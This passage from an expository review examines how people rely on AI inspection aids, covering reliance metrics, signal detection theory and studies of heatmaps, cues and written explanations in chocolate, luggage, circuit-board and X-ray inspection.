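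The researchers suggest that people are experts at recognising everyday objects and know when they are struggling. Participants also had to rate their confidence and saw the correct answer for every image, which may have made them think harder. None of this applies to factory inspectors looking for fractures, who seldom learn what they missed.

The number of possible answers may matter too. With 16 categories, a wrong suggestion is often obvious, since a person who can make out four legs will not accept "bottle". But a wrong "okay" on a mould of chocolate looks just like a correct one.

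In a task with only two answers, the upper limit used here would be too demanding a standard for good use of the aid. If the baggage screener and her aid made their errors independently, at least one of them would be right about 99% of the time. But using her own impression and the aid's verdict, she could be right at most 95% of the time, because she has no way to know which of them is right when they disagree. A researcher who used the 99% limit would count the four-point gap as poor reliance.

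### Switching and keeping one's answer

Signal detection theory describes a whole set of decisions, whereas researchers studying explainable AI usually ask whether people followed each piece of advice for good reason. Raees and Papangelis quote a widely used definition of appropriate reliance, which requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Schemmer and colleagues (2023) measured this by having each person answer alone, see the AI's answer and then decide again.

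Only disagreements count. As *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) explains, cases in which the person and the AI agree from the start don't clearly show reliance. That leaves two rates, whose definitions also appear in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025):

- **Relative AI reliance:** among cases where the person was wrong and the AI right, the share in which she switched to the AI's answer.
- **Relative self-reliance:** among cases where she was right and the AI wrong, the share in which she kept her own answer.

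Suppose an inspector judges 100 moulds alone, and the AI then disagrees with her about 30. The AI is right about 20 of these and she is right about the other ten. She had felt sure of her answer for 12 of the 30 and was right about eight of those, and she had felt unsure about the other 18 and was right about two. The table shows the results of three policies.

| Policy in the 30 disagreements | Times she follows the AI | Correct final answers | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
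|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the AI only when unsure | 18 | 24 | 16 of 20 (80%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Always follow the AI | 30 | 20 | 20 of 20 (100%) | 0 of 10 (0%) |
| Follow the AI 18 times at random | 18 | 16 | 12 of 20 (60%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |

Using two rates is better than counting how often people switch. *Knowing About Knowing* also defines this simpler measure, the switch fraction, but it is 60% for both the first and third policies, even though one is much better than the other.

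Neither rate has a target, however, and appropriate reliance need not mean 100% on both. The first policy scores 80% on each, yet it is the best available to an inspector who knows only her own answer, her confidence and the AI's answer. Under this policy, she still gives up two correct answers for wrong ones. A researcher who defines overreliance as accepting incorrect advice would count both as failures, although avoiding them would have lost her more correct answers on other items.

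Both rates also combine switches to "faulty" with switches to "okay". An inspector who is reluctant to reject anything will switch readily to "okay" and rarely to "faulty", and a single percentage doesn't show this. The problem grows when one kind of item is much more common, as intact moulds are in a factory. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* uses the two rates to study such imbalance in an AI and people's tendency to neglect how common each class is.

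### Following too often and following at the wrong times

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, by Guo and colleagues, defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation, and treats the person's skill at telling good advice from bad separately. Its benchmark is the best possible combination of the person's initial prediction and the AI's recommendation. Its baseline is the better of the two alone, which the team must beat to gain anything from working together.

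The framework then divides the shortfall from the benchmark into two parts. The first is the shortfall a rational decision-maker would have if she had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did. This part is due to following the AI too often or too rarely. The rest is due to following it on the wrong cases.

In the example, the best policy gives 24 correct answers. The inspector who always follows the AI gets 20, the most anyone could get by following it all 30 times, so her loss of four comes entirely from following too often. The inspector who follows at random gets 16. She follows the AI 18 times, as often as under the best policy, so her loss of eight comes entirely from choosing the wrong occasions to follow it.

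These two inspectors need different help. Telling the first how often the AI is wrong might persuade her to keep the answers she is sure of. The second already defers often enough and would gain nothing from a warning about overreliance. She needs a way to judge each of the AI's verdicts, which a highlight is supposed to provide.

The benchmark's accuracy depends on how completely researchers record what the inspector knew. If they record her answer but not her confidence, the best policy in the example is to follow the AI in all 30 disagreements, which gives 20 correct answers. An inspector who uses her confidence well would then score higher than this supposed optimum.

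### What an answer given in advance changes

Both approaches require people to answer before they see the advice because, as *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) explains, agreement alone does not show reliance. Answering first also changes what people do, since an inspector who has committed to "okay" may want to defend it. *Do Students Rely on AI?* cites evidence that people who are more confident in their first answer rely more on themselves, particularly when that answer is correct. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues showed the AI's advice immediately because doctors and others would usually receive it that way. They accepted that this made the advice's influence harder to isolate. To measure it, they used the same 256 images for everyone and compared answers to each image with and without the AI. This comparison works for groups, but it can't show what a particular person would have answered without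 the AI on a particular occasion.

Even when a study records people's initial answers, its choice of what to count can obscure how they used the advice. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) gave 200 people an AI's advice on a price classification task, with or without explanations. They counted switching from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one as a "negative consultation", and switching from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one as a "positive consultation". They counted everything else as "no consultation". That category includes both people who wrongly rejected good advice and people who rightly rejected bad advice, so the counts alone can't show underreliance.

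Explanations made the AI seem more transparent, which was directly associated with fewer negative consultations. But they also increased people's trust in the AI's competence and made them hold it more responsible for the decision, and both were associated with more negative consultations. The researchers found no comparable effects on positive consultations. They controlled the explanations but not how much people trusted the AI or held it responsible, so the evidence that trust and responsibility caused the additional errors is weaker.

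Asking an inspector for an answer before showing her the highlights also means that a misplaced box comes too late to cause the main harm that Müller and colleagues observed, a shortened search. If she has already found the fracture, the misplaced box is unlikely to change her mind. If she has missed it and the box persuades her to keep her "okay", this counts in the two rates only as too little reliance on the AI.

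## How the task, the AI and the inspector change the signs

False alarms did little harm in the chocolate experiments, with or without highlights, although many earlier studies of visual cues had found them more harmful than misses. A researcher who measures blind acceptance by commission errors, in which people accept a false alarm, would therefore find much more of it in those earlier studies than in the chocolate experiments, even if people checked equally carefully in both.

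### Harmless objects that resemble faults

Müller and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the images, since sound chocolate has little that looks like a fault. In other kinds of inspection, the highlighted area often contains something that resembles a target, such as a tree when searching terrain for people, or harmless organic material when screening for explosives at an airport.

Maltz and Shinar (2003) and Yeh and Wickens (2001) found that false alarms led to commission errors when people searched for targets camouflaged in natural terrain. In Yeh and Wickens's study, *Display signaling in augmented reality*, 16 military personnel piloted an unmanned air vehicle and looked for such targets, some of them marked by a cue. One explanation for these errors, according to Müller and colleagues, is that cues made people more willing to call an ambiguous shape a target without making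 them better at telling targets from trees.

Inspectors can make commission errors, where they accept an AI's false alarm, even after checking. An inspector may look closely at a dark patch, remain unsure, and go with the AI's label of "faulty". Under signal detection theory, even an ideal inspector would sometimes do this. Commission errors are good evidence of blind acceptance only when a single look would have exposed the false alarm, such as when the AI draws a box around smooth chocolate.

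Omission errors outside the highlight seem to depend less on look-alikes. Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan (2005) compared direct and indirect cues in a luggage screening task. Müller and colleagues report that direct cues helped people find the marked targets but led them to miss targets elsewhere, an effect called attentional tunnelling. Misplaced cues harmed performance about as much as missing cues. Similarly, participants inspecting chocolate with XAI made about as many errors when highlights were misplaced as when the AI missed a defect. Müller and colleagues had been unsure whether tunnelling would occur with such uniform material, because laboratory research with simple, artificial images had typically found only benefits from cues.

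The eye-movement records fit this account. Participants looked at the chocolate faults for about the same time in every condition, which suggests that they needed little deliberation once they found one. However, the look-alike explanation comes from comparing studies that also differed in their participants, their aids and how often targets appeared. The chocolate experiments had no harmless marks, so they could not test the effect of such marks.

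### Faults that are a matter of degree

Some deviations have no clear boundary between acceptable and unacceptable. Müller and colleagues give the example of a filling that shines through the chocolate across several bars. The inspector can see it immediately but still has to judge whether it is bad enough to discard the mould.

In the conference abstract *Can visual decisions be manipulated by explainable artificial intelligence?*, Müller (2025) reports a test of whether highlights affect such judgements. Every image showed a faulty chocolate bar. Participants decided whether to keep or discard it and rated how severe the fault was. In half the trials, a heatmap marked the areas that had led an AI to judge the bar faulty. Müller expected the heatmaps to make people discard more chocolate.

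The heatmaps had no effect on average, but they had opposite effects on different images. People discarded more bars with the heatmap than without it when faults were large and inconspicuous, and fewer when faults were smaller and more conspicuous. One possible reason is that a patch of colour makes a faint fault look more definite but partly covers a vivid one, though the abstract does not report a test of this.

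The usual signs of overreliance would not reveal either effect. Researchers can't count errors when there is no correct answer, so they have to compare decisions on the same kind of image with and without the aid. Agreement with the AI would also be misleading. The AI had judged every bar faulty, so when a heatmap led people to keep more bars, it influenced their decisions but made them agree with the AI less.

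Both effects occurred only when participants relied entirely on the heatmap without inspecting the original image. This suggests that checking the original protects people from these effects, but if participants chose when to look, those who did may have differed in other ways. The abstract gives no sample size, so the result is better treated as promising than as established.

### Why a better AI catches people out more often

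The more reliable a cue is, the more it tends to help people when it is right and mislead them when it is wrong. Yeh and Wickens compared cues that were 100% and 75% reliable. Yeh (2000), in *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, also tested whether people noticed an unexpected target that appeared with a cued object. They noticed it more often when the cues were partly reliable, presumably because they had more reason to keep looking around.

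Müller and colleagues describe the same paradox for difficult tasks, where cues bring larger benefits and larger losses. Signal detection theory predicts both patterns even for an inspector who uses the aid as well as possible, although they look like growing complacency. The table gives this ideal inspector's error rates, assuming that half of all items are faulty, both kinds of error are equally serious, and the AI is equally reliable on faulty and intact items. A lower *d′* means that faults are harder to tell from sound material.

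| AI verdicts that are right | Inspector's *d′* | Errors without the AI | Errors when the AI is right | Errors when the AI is wrong | All errors with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2 | 16% | 8% | 28% | 14% |
| 90% | 2 | 16% | 2% | 54% | 7% |
| 99% | 2 | 16% | Under 0.1% | 90% | 1% |
| 90% | 1 | 31% | 0.4% | 96% | 10% |
| 90% | 3 | 7% | 1% | 22% | 3% |

As the AI's reliability rises from 70% to 99%, the inspector goes from making errors on about a quarter of the items it gets wrong to nine in ten, while her overall error rate falls from 14% to 1%. Task difficulty has a similar effect. A 90% reliable AI prevents about 21 errors per 100 items when faults are hard to distinguish and only about three when they are easy, but on the harder task the inspector is also far more likely to follow the AI when it is wrong.

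Comparing two studies by the share of wrong advice that people accepted is therefore misleading. People should accept more of it in the study with the better AI or the harder images, even if both groups used the aid equally well.

Zhou varied the aid's reliability in the simulated subway checkpoint. Students saw 100 bags with each kind of alarm, and 30% of the bags contained a forbidden item. With plain "danger" and "safe" verdicts, the students' advantage over the aid alone shrank steadily as the aid's reliability rose from 70% to 90%, as the theory predicts.

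At 90% reliability, students did worse when the aid also gave two less certain messages, "warning" and "possible safe", even though these gave more information about the AI's confidence. Their average *d′* was 1.87, below the aid's own 2.56. In interviews, students with the least reliable aid wanted more information and felt they had to check every "safe" bag, while those with the most reliable aid were willing to follow its advice.

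These results come from only 18 students, six at each level of reliability. The most reliable aid was expected to miss three forbidden items in 100 bags, so its six students would together face 18 misses for each kind of alarm. That is far too few to measure how often people overlook what the AI has missed. Zhou analysed overall sensitivity and response times, which cannot show whether students checked a particular "safe" bag.

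People also respond to how reliable they think an aid is. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which participants decided whether two photographs showed the same person. The researchers gave participants different figures for the AI's accuracy, although its actual accuracy stayed the same. Participants followed its advice more when they believed it was more accurate. Two groups told different things about the same aid can therefore accept different amounts of wrong advice from it.

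### Faults that are hard to see

The harder faults in the second chocolate experiment increased both the benefit of correct highlights and the harm from misplaced ones. Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues (2024) also studied difficulty, in *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance*. Their 34 participants identified objects in 240 noisy photographs. Participants had six seconds to choose one of four labels on their own, then saw the photograph again with the AI's answer and made a second choice. The AI was right 80% of the time. In half of the trials, a heatmap showed which part of the image had influenced the AI's answer.

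An image that one person finds hard may be easy for another, so the researchers estimated each participant's mental workload from brain activity, recorded with an electroencephalography (EEG) cap, instead of asking how difficult each image was. When workload was low, people relied on the AI appropriately, and the two together did better than either alone. When workload was high, people overrelied on the AI and this advantage disappeared. Heatmaps had no significant effect in either case.

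Participants answered before seeing the advice, so the researchers could identify those who gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. But a correct answer to a hard image is often partly a guess. Someone torn between two of the four labels has about an even chance of being right, while the AI is right four times in five. Switching to the AI's answer is therefore sensible, even though it will sometimes be a mistake, and more switching on hard images does not by itself show that people examined them less carefully.

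The heatmaps' lack of effect here is compatible with the chocolate results. The chocolate task involved finding a tiny fault among 81 bars, while this one involved recognising an object. Participants in the object task had also studied the photograph before the heatmap appeared, so it could not have shortened their first look.

### Aids that make checking easier or harder

People also tend to check an aid less when checking takes more work, even if the evidence is clear. A red box reduces that work only for the area it surrounds.

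The shape of a cue can affect how well people search outside the area it marks. Krupinski, Nodine and Kundel (1993) marked possible tumours in radiological images with full circles, dashed circles or pairs of vertical bars. According to Müller and colleagues, full circles were best for detecting targets inside the marked area and worst for those outside it. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, examined the same problem with cues in augmented-reality headsets. Müller and colleagues cite this work as evidence that the most effective cues carry the highest risk of overreliance.

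Designers can instead make the advice harder to get. Kokje and colleagues tested this in three preregistered online experiments on face matching, with an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In the first experiment, 80 people each judged 160 pairs of faces. The AI's verdict appeared with the photographs for half the pairs, while participants had to press a key to see it for the other half.

In one experiment, participants followed the AI more when they had asked for its verdict. In another, the advice included the AI's similarity score for the two faces, as a percentage. Participants followed this advice less when they had to request it, so they accepted fewer wrong suggestions. In the final experiment, advice appeared only if it contradicted an answer the participant had already given, and people were then less likely to follow it. None of these arrangements significantly changed overall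 performance, because people who resisted wrong advice also rejected more correct advice.

People probably ask for a plain verdict when they are unsure, which is when following a good AI makes most sense. This could explain why they agreed with the AI more after asking, even if asking did not make them less critical. To measure the effect of asking, a researcher would have to compare people who were equally unsure before they saw the advice.

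### The length of the session

Most laboratory studies ask people to make dozens of decisions in a row. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, suspected that this tires people and produces some of the overreliance that researchers measure. Their 47 participants read 50 short biographies and chose each person's profession from five options with the help of an AI. Half of the conditions included explanations, which highlighted words in the text.

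The researchers divided the biographies into ten blocks of five and put exactly one wrong AI prediction in each. This let them track how often people accepted wrong advice as the series progressed. They randomised the order of the blocks so that later biographies were not systematically harder. Some participants completed all ten blocks in one session, while others received one block at a time by WhatsApp, with at least an hour between blocks.

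People accepted more wrong predictions and spent less time on each biography as they went on. For a single session without explanations, the fitted share of wrong predictions accepted rose from about 47% in the first block to about 60% in the last. The time per biography fell from about 24 seconds to about 10.

Short sessions did not clearly help. In an analysis of the trend across blocks, people in short sessions accepted significantly more wrong advice on average, but a comparison of individual participants showed no significant difference. Only people who had short sessions without explanations showed no increase, and Zhang and colleagues advise caution about this result. Each condition had only about 12 people, so one person's answer could change a block's rate by about eight percentage points. Participants also complained about having so many sessions, which may have been as tiring as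 one long one.

The decline in time does not show why people agreed more. They may have become tired, learned to read the biographies faster, or noticed that the AI was usually right and adjusted to it. Adjusting to it would be good use of the AI if they were less accurate alone. The study recorded no unaided answers, so it cannot separate these possibilities or show how many of the misleading biographies people would have misread without the AI.

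AutoCAMS participants, who had been trained and told to check, did not reduce their necessary checks over 18 correct diagnoses. Repetition therefore does not always increase acceptance, although little can be concluded about a factory shift from such a short session. Zhang and colleagues chose short sessions because long series misrepresent many real decisions. Production-line inspectors do work through long series, so an increase in their acceptance over a session would be a finding about their work rather than an artefact of the experiment.

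### Factory workers and radiologists

Students searching for faults in a laboratory know the product less well than working inspectors do. Müller and colleagues cite studies of airport security by Hättenschwiler and colleagues (2018) and Huegli and colleagues (2020), in which cues helped most when screeners did poorly without them, because the targets were hard to distinguish or the screeners had less experience. In mammography, the software helped less able readers but made the most able ones worse. Results from novices may therefore exaggerate how much a highlight helps experts and hide some of the harm it does them.

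*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, by Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, reports two preregistered experiments with experts. In 2021, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland each inspected 200 images of circuit boards, with a picture of a faultless board for comparison. In 2024, 113 radiologists in the United States each looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. The researchers randomly assigned participants to an AI that gave only a score from 0 to 100 or to one that also gave a heatmap. A score below 90 indicated a possible defect or lesion.

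The table shows the average results. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty items people identified and the share of intact items they passed.

| Measure | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct AI verdicts followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI verdicts overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
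| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Time per image | 5.0 s | 4.9 s | 10.7 s | 10.3 s |

Like the chocolate participants, the factory workers did worse with black-box AI than the AI did alone (its balanced accuracy was 95.6%), and visual explanations helped mainly by making them less likely to overrule correct verdicts. But the workers' heatmaps also helped them overrule wrong verdicts, which the highlights had not done for the chocolate participants.

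In the chocolate factory, an "okay" came with no highlight, whereas the circuit-board heatmaps marked any area that deviated from a faultless board. The heatmaps may have given some sign of a defect even when the score stayed above 90, and workers could compare the marked area with the reference picture. The experiment does not show whether workers used the heatmaps this way.

The workers overruled too many of the AI's wrong verdicts for blind acceptance to have been widespread. However, the AI's accuracy implies that it was wrong about only five of the 200 boards, with two misses and three false alarms. The 96.9% is about 126 correct decisions out of 130, all about the same five images, and a different five might have been much harder to judge.

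Heatmaps made the radiologists agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. This still improved their overall performance, because the AI was right on 45 of the 50 X-rays. On average, heatmaps led each radiologist to accept about 4 more correct verdicts and about 0.3 more wrong ones.

The radiologists did not accept the AI's verdicts blindly either. They found 90.4% of the lesions on average, while the AI alone found five of the seven, or 71.4%. They must therefore have found at least two thirds of the lesions the AI missed, so the wrong verdicts they accepted were mostly false alarms. With heatmaps, they must have accepted at least 60% of the AI's false alarms.

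Look-alikes should produce this pattern. A missing component on a circuit board is easy to confirm, but a healthy lung contains shadows that resemble lesions. The radiologists may have examined a highlighted shadow and mistaken it for a lesion because of the AI, or they may have made the same mistake without it. The experiment had no group without AI and did not record eye movements, so it cannot distinguish these explanations. Response times do not help, because they were similar with and without heatmaps.

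Senoner and colleagues also gave the circuit-board task to people without experience, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Heatmaps raised these novices' balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, slightly less than the 7.7 points for factory workers, contrary to what the airport studies would suggest. Both the workers and the radiologists were experienced, so whether a highlight helps people reject bad advice may depend more on the type of fault than on expertise.

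In both experiments, the researchers classified images by whether the AI's verdict was right, so they didn't separately test heatmaps that marked the wrong place. The good results may be partly due to heatmaps seldom pointing away from the fault. Faults also appeared in 14% of images, more often than in the participants' normal work, which gave the participants more reason to keep searching.

### Explanations in words

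A written explanation can add details that a highlight leaves out, such as the size and position of an opacity on an X-ray and the disease it suggests. Kayser and colleagues compared written explanations with highlights, called saliency maps, in a study of 85 doctors and medical students, most of whom were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 20 chest X-rays with no explanation, 20 with a saliency map, 20 with text and 20 with both. The AI was right in about 70% of cases.

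When the AI was wrong, participants who saw only text were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those who saw only a saliency map, and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both. Text with a lot of correct information was especially misleading. When it accompanied a wrong verdict, participants were about 10% more likely to agree with the AI than when they had no explanation.

The same readiness to agree helped when the AI was right but its explanation was poor. People given text then did 6.6 points better than people given saliency maps. Across all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. Text seems mostly to have made people more likely to agree with the AI. They agreed with it 67.3% of the time with text alone, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions.

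Participants ranked the text-only system highest on average and the one with saliency maps lowest, below even the system that gave no explanations. They also estimated that the AI with saliency maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although both were equally accurate. In this study, unlike in parts of AutoCAMS, people's attitudes and behaviour moved in the same direction.

The greater agreement came with slower decisions. Participants took 36.0 seconds per case without an explanation, 39.6 with a saliency map and 42.8 with text. A researcher looking for overreliance in faster decisions would have missed it. Participants probably spent the extra time reading, so the longer times do not show that they examined the X-ray more closely. They may have looked at the image less because the text described it, or looked just as long but used the description to interpret what they saw.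 The study recorded only decisions, ratings and total times, which are consistent with either possibility.

The researchers compared many combinations of explanation and correctness, so any single difference of a few points deserves some caution. The study also took place online and did not follow people over time. Daily users of such a system might learn that a wrong diagnosis can come with fluent text.

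### Inspection on a running production line

Most of these studies showed people one image at a time and waited for an answer, but many factories do not work like this. *Human-Centered Explainability for Industrial Inspection* (Aharari, 2026) contrasts two food production lines. On one, an operator places a tray of frozen seafood under a camera and confirms the AI's verdict on its size and weight. On the other, packages move past continuously while the AI checks whether an oxygen indicator has changed colour, and the operator steps in only when the AI reports a problem.

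On the seafood line, the operator decides on every tray, so researchers could count omission and commission errors much as they did with chocolate. On the conveyor, she makes no separate decision about the packages the AI passes. She could ignore hundreds of them, and only a record of where she looked would show it. An omission there resembles the monitoring failures Moray discussed, and researchers would have to judge it by how often she sampled the packages.

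Aharari proposes showing more evidence when the AI is less confident or an error would be more serious. If the AI's confidence is above about 90%, the operator normally sees only a brief summary. This would save effort on routine items, but it would leave her with little to check when the AI was confident and wrong. She might learn to take missing evidence as a sign that the AI is right. The paper presents two interface prototypes and a plan to compare them with ordinary interfaces on errors, response times, trust ratings and possibly eye tracking. It does not yet report how operators behave with the prototypes.
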